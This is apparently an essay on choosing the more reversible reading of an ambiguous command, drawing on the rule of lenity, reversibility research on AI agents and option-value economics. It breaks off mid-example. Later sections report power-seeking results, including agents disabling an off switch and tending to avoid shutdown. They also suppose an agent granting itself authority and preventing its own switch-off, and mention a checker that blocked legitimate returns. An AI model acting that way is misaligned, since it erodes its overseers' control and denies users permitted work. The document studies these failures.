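# Irreversibility and Option Value in Choosing Between Readings of an Ambiguous Command

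## Ambiguous commands and the case for the reading that can be undone

A command is ambiguous when its recipient can read it in more than one way and the readings lead to different actions. The usual remedy is to ask the person who gave it. The problem is harder when that person cannot answer and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime.

Suppose a manager writes to an employee, "Drop the Leeds warehouse", and is then unreachable until tomorrow. She may mean "take it off this quarter's plan", which she can reverse in the morning. She may also mean "give notice and end the lease", which the company cannot reverse once the lease has ended, because the landlord is free to let the building to somebody else. Both are ordinary requests, and the employee cannot tell from her message which one she wants.

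The manager here is the **principal**, the person or body that gives the command and on whose behalf someone else acts. The **agent** is whoever must carry out the command, whether a person or an AI system. A **reading** is one of the things the principal could plausibly have meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a paper on language models, offers a test for telling readings apart. It has a model list up to five interpretations of an unclear question, each precise enough to answer without further doubt and each leading to a meaningfully different answer. Readings of a command should likewise lead to different actions. If "drop it" and "shelve it" both result in the same edit to the same plan, they are one reading.

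A reading must be more than grammatical to be plausible. "Drop" can also mean "let fall", but nobody would think the manager meant that. Courts apply a similar test. Corriston (2024) notes that the U.S. Supreme Court recently accepted that a sentencing statute had two grammatically permissible readings and still ruled against the defendant who relied on one of them.

An **irreversible action** is one whose effects the principal cannot restore, or can restore only with prohibitive expense or effort. Restoration returns the earlier state, while compensation makes up for its loss but leaves some difference, as when the company finds another warehouse in Leeds at a higher rent. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can adapt when users revise their requests, defines an action slightly differently, as reversible if some further action would leave the world exactly as it was,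 and irreversible if no compensation exists or the compensation costs too much. It also distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which the agent can always discard, from its changes to the world, only some of which it can undo. The employee can still change his mind about what "drop" means after he posts the letter to the landlord, but by then he cannot take the letter back.

### The criterion

The criterion is short: among the plausible readings, prefer the one that leaves the principal most able to choose again.

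In the Leeds case it favours changing the plan. If the employee takes the warehouse off the plan and the manager meant the lease, she tells him so tomorrow and he gives notice a day late. If he gives notice and she meant the plan, no later instruction from her can undo it. The employee can see that the second mistake is worse without knowing which reading she meant. Economists who study irreversible investments have put a value on being able to decide later, and their work formalises the argument.

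The preferred reading need not be the most likely one. The employee may suspect that his manager meant the lease and still do better to start with the plan, because a wrong guess there would do so little harm. If he were nearly certain that she meant the lease, acting on that reading could be the better choice, so a usable rule needs a threshold for how certain he must be.

The criterion is also comparative, so it can guide a choice even when neither reading is fully reversible. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) repeats an example, taken from a catalogue of failures that Microsoft's AI Red Team compiled, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" a specific record deletes the entire database table. Deleting one record may be permanent too, but a user who wanted the whole table gone could then ask again. If the agent deletes the table, a user who wanted only one record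 gone loses all the others.

A settled rule also makes an agent's behaviour more predictable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent given an underspecified instruction may follow a different reasonable strategy on each run, and that only some of those strategies meet the evaluator's requirements. A principal who sends the same command twice could then get an edited plan the first time and a terminated lease the second.

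The criterion ranks only things the principal might have meant, so it does not allow the employee to substitute a milder act of his own invention, such as asking the landlord for a rent reduction.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps

In everyday speech, people call almost any unclear message ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists in many fields find it useful to distinguish ambiguity from related phenomena such as vagueness and underspecification. The distinction matters here because the criterion fits some of these cases much better than others.

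"Drop the Leeds warehouse" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, each complete enough to act on. "Scale back the Leeds warehouse" is vague because it has one meaning but leaves unclear how far to go. "Give notice on the warehouse", sent to an employee whose company leases two, is incomplete because the employee knows he should give notice but not on which warehouse.

American criminal law treats ambiguity and vagueness differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) describes a money-laundering statute in which "proceeds" could mean either net profits or gross receipts. A plurality of the justices resolved this ambiguity by choosing net profits. The report also describes three related provisions covering felonies that carry a "substantial" or "serious potential" risk of injury. The justices did not have two distinct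 meanings to choose between in those provisions, and they struck them down as too vague to give fair notice. The distinction is not always strict, since courts sometimes save a vague statute by interpreting it narrowly.

Missing details call for a different approach. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of "give Sarah a bonus", sent to an agent whose payroll tool requires an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. The user has not said which Sarah, how much or why. Comparing readings does not help much, because no reading of the instruction specifies the amount. An agent that fills in a default makes a decision for the user and presents it as following the instruction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, a test of whether AI agents know when to hold back, likewise put ambiguous actions and missing parameters in separate categories.

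The criterion works best when the agent has a short list of complete readings. It can still help somewhat with a vague command, since a small cut usually leaves room for a larger one. When the command leaves out a fact, the agent mostly needs to find that fact.

### Irreversible is not the same as severe

The criterion concerns irreversibility, meaning whether the principal can undo the result afterwards. It is easily confused with advice to avoid big actions, which concerns severity, or how much is at stake if the agent is wrong.

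The severity of a mistake doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Suppose the employee takes an unclear message as an instruction to order a full set of new racking. The sum is large, but the supplier accepts returns for a full refund, so the manager cancels the order the next morning and gets the money back. Now suppose the employee sends a colleague a "see you Thursday" meant for someone else. He cannot unsend it, but nobody minds.

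An agent that considered only severity would hesitate over the racking, even when the order was the most useful thing it could do before the manager returned, while one that considered only irreversibility would worry about every message. The criterion therefore has to concern choices the principal would want to be able to undo, so it must also weigh severity.

A tally of damage can still miss some of the harm done by an irreversible action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an early irreversible step in a longer task narrows the corrections available later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. Liu and colleagues report a case in which a user asked an AI travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and honestly reported that the rebooking had failed, but the user was left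 with neither booking. Checking for a seat before cancelling would have kept the original flight available with almost no extra effort.

### The rule of lenity

Criminal law has a rule that favours the less drastic reading of an ambiguous command. Under the **rule of lenity**, when a criminal statute has two plausible interpretations, judges adopt the one better for the defendant. Harawa's *Reviving lenity* recounts an early American case, *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820). Wiltberger was accused of manslaughter aboard an American ship on a river in China, under a statute that punished killings on the "high seas". Chief Justice John Marshall conceded that the government's broad reading had some force as policy, but rejected it because a river is not the high seas and the power to define crimes belongs to the legislature.

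In *United States v. Bass* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an ambiguous statute. Congress had made it a crime for a convicted felon to receive, possess or transport a firearm "in commerce or affecting commerce". Bass, a convicted felon, had possessed a pistol and a shotgun, and prosecutors had not tried to link either gun to interstate commerce. He was guilty if the quoted phrase applied only to "transports", but if it applied to all three verbs, the government had not proved its case. The majority found that the wording favored the second, narrower reading, though the legislative history, taken alone, might favor the first. It adopted the narrower reading and set the conviction aside.

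The majority favored lenity because people deserve fair warning of what the law will punish, and because legislatures, not courts, should define crimes. It also made an argument about the balance between federal and state power. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the statute clear enough. He wrote that someone who would welcome "a cat, a dog, or a cow that jumps over the moon" expects only the cow to jump.

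As his dissent suggests, much of the difficulty is in deciding whether a text is ambiguous at all. Shadgett (2022), in *Unified Approach to Lenity*, describes the modern method as a rigid sequence in which the court first decides in the abstract whether the statute is ambiguous, and only then turns to the narrower reading. Courts have not settled how much doubt the first step requires. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022), a man had broken into ten storage units in one building in one night, and a 15-year minimum sentence depended on whether he had committed those crimes on different "occasions". Justice Gorsuch argued that reasonable minds could differ, and that any reasonable doubt should be resolved in the defendant's favor. Justice Kavanaugh, as SCOTUSblog reported, wanted to reserve lenity for "grievously ambiguous" statutes, which would mean that it rarely if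 ever matters. According to Harawa, every federal court of appeals has applied both standards at some point.

*Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes* (Johnson, 2024) examined the 43 cases in which the Supreme Court construed penal statutes from its 2013 through 2022 terms. The justices tended to read the statutes narrowly, but they never firmly relied on the rule of lenity to do so. The rule of lenity is better evidence that lawyers find the less drastic reading attractive than that judges apply a settled formula.

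### Why "less drastic" needs a measure

Lenity works as well as it does because judges can usually tell which of two punishments is harsher. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Bell v. United States* (1955) that courts resolve doubts against the "harsher punishment". But comparing severity does not settle every case. *United States v. Evans* (1948) concerned a penalty clause with at least three inconsistent readings, and perhaps four, ranging from no penalty to a fine and imprisonment for every person harboured. Rather than pick one, the justices held the clause too uncertain to apply to concealing or harbouring, left Congress to fix it, and upheld the dismissal of the indictment. The *Bass* majority did not always take the mildest option. After deciding that the government must show a link with commerce, it declined to define that link as narrowly as it could, because doing so would have disregarded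 the statute's purpose.

Ordinary commands have no such scale. Taking Leeds off the quarterly plan might upset several teams within hours, while giving notice on the lease takes one letter that nobody else in the company will see. Ending the lease is less drastic in terms of visible disruption but more drastic in terms of money committed or the number of people affected next year, so an agent told only to prefer the less drastic reading could justify either.

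Reversibility is a good candidate for the missing measure because the employee lacks one piece of information, what his manager meant, and expects to have it tomorrow. Ranking the readings by what she could still do tomorrow leaves the decision to her. He can also often check beforehand how reversible each reading is, by looking at the notice clause in the lease or the supplier's refund terms, without guessing how much she values the warehouse.

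Lenity alone does not justify preferring the reversible reading. It rests on fair warning and the separation of powers, and it protects the defendant, whereas that preference protects the principal who gave the command. Harawa describes lenity as a rule about who bears the risk of uncertainty. In his view the government should bear it, since Congress can always rewrite an unclear law. An employee who picks the reversible reading acts more like a caretaker, putting the risk of a day's delay on his manager to spare her a permanent loss.

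Whether that is a good trade depends on three things. The first is what the principal can really undo. Some landlords will let a tenant withdraw a notice, and some "temporary" changes to a plan set off commitments elsewhere. The second is what waiting will reveal. If the manager will come back and explain what she meant, keeping her choice open is worth something, but if she will never say more than she already has, waiting leaves nobody better placed to choose. The third is how much the manager loses by waiting, which may be a day's rent or much more. If the right to end the lease expires at midnight, she cannot undo the employee's decision to leave it in place.

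## What makes an action hard to undo, and for whom

An undo command does not guarantee that the principal can get back what she had. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied what happens when AI agents use software tools, and they give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
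- The principal can put that state back herself, with the authority she already has.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

They use "principal" for whoever would carry out the recovery, which in the Leeds case is the manager. Her quarterly plan meets all three requirements if it is in a shared document that keeps old versions, she can edit it, and nobody outside the company has read it. The letter to the landlord fails two. The company still has a perfect copy of the lease, but only the landlord can put the lease back in force, and he has already received the notice.

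### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy for an AI agent. The everyday examples in this table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday action | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading the lease | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back, with all three requirements met | Changing a date in a private document that keeps old versions | Act, then tell the principal |
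| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that reaches a state the principal accepts as equivalent | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Cancelling a colleague's door pass, which only the security office can reissue | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No step recalls the effect or makes up for it | Telling a supplier a confidential price | Never act without explicit authorisation |

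The most serious effect of an action determines its class, and an action that the classifier does not recognise goes into R4.

R1 covers restoration and R2 covers compensation, but one of the paper's database tests shows how fine the line between them can be. An agent creates a table and then deletes it. If the table's rows were numbered automatically, the deletion leaves behind an empty internal table, which is harmless but means the database is not exactly as it was. Compensation counts as R2 only if the principal accepts what is left over and somebody knows the cost beforehand. Renting another warehouse in Leeds would not qualify until the company knew the rent.

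An action can also change class over time. The letter belongs in R3 as long as the landlord might still agree to tear up the notice, and in R4 once he has signed a new tenant.

None of the classes measures severity: as Waghmare and Sufi point out, a compensable action can still hurt people before the compensation arrives.

### How far to trust a label

The authors labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to software. They wrote the labels with AI assistance and still describe them as drafts. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115 in R4 and 31 in R1.

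Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six. He mostly agreed with the draft at the two ends of the scale, on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, he kept only one in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

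The only reviewer was also an author and worked from AI suggestions, so he cannot settle which set of labels is right, and the paper does not claim that he did. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who would carry out the recovery. Those are two of the three requirements, so people who accept the same definition of "restorable" can still disagree about almost every tool it is meant for.

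Tool makers publish hints, such as whether a tool is "destructive", but these hints cannot express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes for 481 tools, and the classes differed from their draft labels for 118 tools.

In one set of recovery tests, an agent edited a file, another writer changed it, and the researchers then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

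Similar things happened in Git, a version-control system, and in a database. In Git, a contributor had saved a version after the agent's, so the command to go back one version removed the contributor's version and left the agent's, although the contributor's file survived on disk. In the database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check that only compared before and after would have reported a successful recovery.

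These were small tests on made-up data, with two versions of each Git and database scenario. They show that a restoration can destroy later work, but not how often this happens in practice. One label can also cover very different outcomes, as a test with web browsers showed. When the researchers closed and reopened a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox brought the text back, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor.

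A label helps an agent rank readings most when the readings are far apart. If one reading only requires looking something up and the other discloses a secret, the choice is easy and the label is probably right. If one is in R1 and the other in R2, the difference may come from whoever wrote the labels. The employee in Leeds would do better to ask about the particular case: what the manager would have to restore tomorrow, whether she could do it alone, and what her colleagues might have done by then. If three of them rebuild their own schedules this afternoon around a plan without Leeds, restoring the old version tomorrow would damage their work.

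### Scores instead of classes

Several researchers have tried to replace classes with a number. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's proposed action by searching for a sequence of actions that would undo it. A human curator first records how each tool can be reversed. An exact inverse gets a score equal to the curator's confidence in it, up to 1. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a time limit, gets that score if the condition holds and zero otherwise. A compensating step gets the confidence multiplied by (1 − loss), where loss is the share of value the step fails to recover. Permanent consumption and outside side effects score zero.

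A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks anything below 0.80. With invented numbers, the change to the Leeds plan might score 1, because the employee can restore the old version. The notice to the landlord would score 0, because it is an outside side effect. If the curator instead counted a replacement warehouse as compensation, with full confidence and a loss of 0.3, the notice would score 0.7, and the program would still block it.

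Kang and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer-service tasks, with six AI models in three businesses. It improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks. There the program often blocked returns and exchanges, which can be what a customer has asked for, and the authors think this may explain the lower scores. Blocking such requests also shows why irreversibility should decide between plausible readings but should not by itself be a reason to refuse a clear request.

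The search for inverses may not have caused the gains either. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, the researchers removed every kind of reversal except exact inverses. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so the program blocked nearly everything that would change a booking. The average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The program also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

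*Revisable by Design* proposes a simpler measure, the reversibility ratio, which is the share of the tools available for a task that either leave the world unchanged or have an exact inverse. Suppose the employee can read the lease, edit the plan, write to the landlord, and order racking with a restocking fee. Reading the lease changes nothing and an edit to the plan can be exactly reversed, so two of his four tools qualify and the ratio is 0.5.

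The ratio describes his toolkit, so a company could use it to compare two jobs, or to see what it would gain by giving an agent safer tools. But it cannot rank readings, because it is 0.5 whichever thing the manager meant. Counting only the actions that each reading requires would not fix this, since harmless steps would dilute the harmful one. An employee who read nine documents and then ended the lease would score 0.9. Scoring by the weakest step, as Kang and colleagues do, avoids that problem.

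### Counting what the principal can still reach

An older measure compares the situations that remain possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage AI agents from doing needless damage on the way to a goal, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route across a room. A simple penalty for being unable to return to the earlier state reaches its maximum with the first broken vase, so breaking another 99 adds nothing to it.

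Their alternative, **relative reachability**, averages the loss over all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state after the action and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over every state x in the set S, which contains |S| states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a predictable world, the simplest version is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. The formula counts only states that have become harder to reach.

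The manager in Leeds might want one of three things tomorrow. The table shows which of them she could still have. R measures what the manager can reach, not what the employee can.

| What she might want | If he does nothing | If he changes the plan | If he gives notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds on the plan, lease running | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leeds off the plan, lease running | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lease ending | 1 | 1 | 1 |
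| **Penalty** | **0** | **0** | **2/3** |

Changing the plan leaves her no worse off on this measure, because she can still end the lease tomorrow. Giving notice removes two of the three possibilities.

The score depends on how the employee draws up the list. If he divided "on the plan" into four states, one for each quarter of the year, giving notice would score 5/6. The ranking would stay the same here, but if both readings closed something off, he could reverse it by describing one side in more detail. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, since people care about some states much more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. That is sensible, but the measure then needs some knowledge of what the principal values, which an ambiguous command leaves partly unclear.

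The choice of baseline also matters. If an agent compares everything with the state in which it started, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the researchers' simulated worlds, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive, but it works badly when doing nothing is dangerous, as in the researchers' example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel leads to a crash.

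In the test where an agent had to push a box out of its way, relative reachability led the agent to take a slightly longer route that kept the box out of a corner. The simpler penalty did not, because it treated both pushes as equally irreversible. These worlds were all small grids. The exact calculation compares every state with every other, which the authors say is impractical in anything more complex. An employee or an AI agent at work has to use a short list of states that the principal might plausibly want instead. Even so, relative reachability suits the choice between readings better than the other two measures, because it compares where each reading would leave her.

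### How reversible steps add up

If every step had an exact inverse that stayed available, the manager could reverse a series of steps by undoing the last one first and working back to the start. A series becomes irreversible when one step removes the means of undoing another, or when undoing them all would take too much time, money or effort.

Suppose the employee has a price list and a backup copy of it. If he overwrites the list, he can restore it from the backup, and if he deletes the backup, he can make another from the list. If he does both, the old prices are gone. An agent that checked only whether each step was reversible from the starting position would approve both.

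Small costs can add up until an action is impractical to undo. If the employee starts emptying the Leeds warehouse, one lorry load can come back for a few hundred pounds. After forty loads, the manager may find that returning the stock costs more than it is worth, which makes the move irreversible for her in practice. A score based on the weakest step does not reflect this accumulation, because forty steps with the same small loss score no worse than one. A version of relative reachability accounts for it by multiplying by a discount for each step needed to reach a state. With the discount of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used, a state one step away counts as 0.99 and a state a hundred steps away as about 0.37.

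Some effects arrive later than the action that causes them. If an agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase breaks only when it falls off, and by then a step-by-step comparison may treat the breakage as something that was going to happen anyway. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting forward the situations with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing more. The employee faces the same problem when he puts a letter in the out-tray. He can take it back until the afternoon collection, so he should judge the action by where the letter will be that evening.

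Information is harder to contain. An agent that reads a confidential file and then fetches a web page may leak the file, even though reading changes nothing and fetching usually looks harmless, because the request for the page can carry the file's contents to an outside server. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read something, treats any action that can send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

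They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents, some of which contained planted attacks. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the guard would have asked for approval before that action every time. A simpler rule, which asked before any action that writes data, would have caught 18 of them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating web pages as a possible leak, and nobody knows what the agents or their users would have done after a real pause.

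An agent should therefore judge a series of actions by comparing the state it expects at the end with the state just before the command. If it has to undo part of the series, it need not always return to the beginning. *Revisable by Design* used simulated tasks in which users changed their requests partway through. An agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting step produced work of about the same quality as one that undid everything and started again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). It threw away fewer than one completed step per run, while the full restart threw away more than 11.

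### Whose options the agent keeps open

An instruction to "keep options open" leaves out whose options they are. An AI agent that is unsure about the Leeds command could prepare for both readings by giving itself authority to sign for the company and making sure nobody switches it off before tomorrow. It would then be ready for whatever the manager might say, but she would have less control over it.

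Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical reason to take this seriously. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it in a given state by averaging the best results the agent could obtain from there under many possible reward functions. A reward function assigns a value to every state. They exclude the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it.

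Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers. By this measure, the second agent has more power, whatever its goal turns out to be.

Their central result compares two actions, one of which leads to a copy of every future the other offers and to others as well. Under some further conditions on which states the agent can return to, the action with more futures tends to give the agent more power and tends to be the best choice. Here, "tends to" means that for any reward function, among all the ways to rearrange which states receive which rewards, at least as many favour the action with more futures as favour the other. For some reward functions, strictly more do.

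Shutdown is a special case because the researchers represent it as a state the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future and several other final states are available, avoiding shutdown is best under most arrangements of the rewards.

The theorems apply only to worlds with finitely many states, agents that choose perfectly, and environments with the right symmetries. They also count every arrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to AI systems that learn imperfectly, but they do not prove it. They also say they do not yet understand when a power-seeking agent takes power from others.

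Krakovna and colleagues gave agents a chance to disable an off switch that would otherwise end the task early. With doing nothing as the baseline, agents disabled the switch under versions of the relative-reachability penalty that penalised them only for losing options. They left it alone under versions that also penalised gaining options, though the researchers warn that such versions can get in the way of useful changes. A penalty designed to prevent irreversible damage could therefore make an agent harder to stop, because it measured what the agent could reach.

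The criterion protects the principal's choices, which is the reply to the objection. An agent that follows it should accept a smaller role whenever that leaves her better able to decide. In the Leeds case, the agent should change the plan and leave its own permissions as they are.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested a version of this idea. They trained agents to increase a person's **empowerment**, which measures how much the person's own actions determine what happens next. Formally:

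E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose the actions. In a simple, predictable world, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Opening a door doesn't increase it if the door is too small for her or leads to a room she can already enter.

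In one experiment, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. An agent could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. When the agent tried to infer the goal from a list that included every space, the person succeeded in 50% of trials. When the list had only two goals and left out the real one, the person succeeded in 55%. When the agent instead increased the person's empowerment, the person succeeded in every trial.

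The failures in the experiment resemble those of an employee who commits to the wrong reading of a command. The agent guessed the wrong goal and pushed a block on top of the real one. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the agent no further information, and neither made any further progress.

Inference worked better when the agent had a short list of goals that included the real one. It succeeded every time, in an average of 2.57 steps, compared with 4.8 for empowerment. Protecting the person's options was slower and helped mainly when the agent's list of goals was long or wrong. An employee who is sure his manager meant one of two things, and who will see more evidence as he works, has less reason to hold back than one who may have misunderstood her altogether.

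Measuring a person's options becomes difficult in larger settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that the method of Du and colleagues did worse than a random agent on moderately and very complex versions of the grid task. The paper's own competing method did better, so the failure may lie in how Du and colleagues estimated empowerment rather than in the goal of increasing it.

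Krakovna and colleagues point out a further weakness of counting options. If an agent destroys one possibility and creates another, the total may not change. Ending the Leeds lease might free enough money for the manager to choose among several new sites, leaving her with as many options as before, but if she wanted to keep Leeds, she has still lost it. Relative reachability includes that loss because each state is measured separately, with no credit for gains elsewhere.

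### When other people pay for the principal's flexibility

Protecting the manager's options can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using three simulated figures on a grid: a user, a bystander, and an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment. They compared the bystander's influence over events with its influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids they generated.

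An assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without any hostile aim. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own work. Each reservation is small, and the manager can cancel any of them. The paper proves that a bystander ends up with less influence overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough, and the bystander's gains elsewhere do not make up for the losses.

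Measures based on reachability can miss this kind of harm. A colleague may still get a room if the assistant happens to release one, so the outcome remains possible, but the colleague can do nothing to bring it about. The simulated people in these experiments followed fixed strategies, while real colleagues would complain or start booking rooms earlier. The results varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. That suggests designers can reduce the problem without making the assistant less useful.

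The criterion protects only the principal, so it needs a limit. An agent should not call a reading reversible just because the principal can reverse it, if other people would lose something they cannot get back. Suppose the employee, to keep every option open, tells the agency workers at Leeds not to accept other shifts until his manager replies. She can release them with one phone call in the morning, but by then they will have lost the shifts they turned down. The company could pay them for the lost day, but that would compensate for the loss rather than undo it, and they never agreed to wait. The employee can change the plan without giving them that instruction and still leave his manager free to choose tomorrow.

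## Calculating the value of keeping a choice open

Leaving the lease alone until tomorrow keeps the manager's choice open but causes a day's delay. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for wild land and then for business investments. Their methods can show whether keeping her choice open is worth the delay.

### Developing wild land

A development project can permanently change a landscape before anyone knows what the landscape is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such projects to some extent. In the same year, Claude Henry published two papers on irreversible decisions, including *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

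Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the argument. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now, later or never, and she cannot undo the development. She knows what each choice will bring in now but not what it will bring in later, because the land may contain something useful that researchers have yet to find. She will know by the time she makes her second decision.

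Suppose the land will be worth 6 later if she develops it, and either 10 or 0, with equal chances, if she keeps it wild. If she had to choose before finding out which, she would compare 6 with an average of 5 and develop it. If she can find out first, she will keep the land wild half the time and get 10, and develop it the other half and get 6, for an average of 8. Being able to find out first is therefore worth 2, the difference between 8 and the 6 she would get by choosing now.

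In general, let W be the later benefit of wild land, D the later benefit of developed land, and E the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The gain from finding out first is:

E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

The planner gets the first term by picking the better use of the land in each case and then taking the average. She gets the second by taking the average for each use and then picking the better one. The first can never be smaller than the second, and she loses the difference if she develops the land today, because she is left with D whatever she learns. Fisher and Hanemann call this difference option value, but Arrow and Fisher originally called it **quasi-option value**.

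The planner must also be able to learn without developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the information comes from research, such as testing plants, and arrives whether or not she builds. This condition usually holds for commands. The manager in Leeds will explain what she meant whatever the employee does today, though her explanation will be much less useful to him if he has already ended the lease.

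To show how to measure option value, Fisher and Hanemann used a wild relative of corn from the mountains of western Mexico that grows back every year without replanting. Using partly invented assumptions, they estimated the expected future benefit of developing its habitat at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion. Although development was worth far more, the option value was still $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop the habitat now only if the first-period benefit of doing so exceeds that of preservation by at least $0.328 billion. They admit to "cheating" a little, since botanists had already found the plant.

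Estimates for real decisions are rare. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to learn more first came to over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvements, though the survey had only 158 respondents. The value seems to depend heavily on the decision, so the employee has to work it out for his own case.

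### The widget factory

Businesses face the same problem when they cannot get their money back from an investment. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when a firm should pay for such a project if its value keeps changing. Their 1982 working paper opens with a proposed canal through the Everglades. The government can reverse a decision to wait, but it cannot repair the wetland after digging, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

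Dixit and Pindyck brought this approach to a wider audience in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat the chance to invest as a **real option**, by analogy with a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example that needs only arithmetic. A firm can build a widget factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, starting at once, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

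If the firm builds now, it gets $100 at once and expects an average of $100 in every later year. At 10% interest, those payments are worth $1,100 today. That is $300 more than the factory costs, so the firm should build under the usual investment rule, which is to go ahead if the expected benefits exceed the costs.

If the firm waits a year, it can see whether the price has risen before deciding to build. If the price has risen, the factory would be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. If the price has fallen, the factory would be worth only $550, so the firm would keep its $800. The average gain is $425 next year, which is worth $386 today.

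Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, and this difference is the value of the flexibility. If the firm could only build now or never, it would build now.

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the chance that the news will change the firm's decision. If the factory cost $500, the firm would build it at either price, so waiting would only lose a year's revenue. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, or if it costs the original $800 and the chance of a price rise is above 88%. He adds that some firms cannot wait, for example because a mineral lease is about to expire.

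The example does not depend on the firm disliking risk. Pindyck supposes that the firm could protect itself from price changes by selling widgets in advance on a futures market. Building today would still be worth $300 and waiting $386. The employee in Leeds can likewise have a good reason to wait without being timid.

### Putting numbers on the Leeds command

Suppose that, if the manager meant the lease, ending it today would gain the company £40,000 compared with doing nothing. Ending it tomorrow would gain £39,000, so the cost of delay is £1,000. If she did not mean the lease, ending it on either day would lose the company £200,000. The employee thinks there is a 90% chance that she meant the lease. If he waits, she will tell him tomorrow whether she did.

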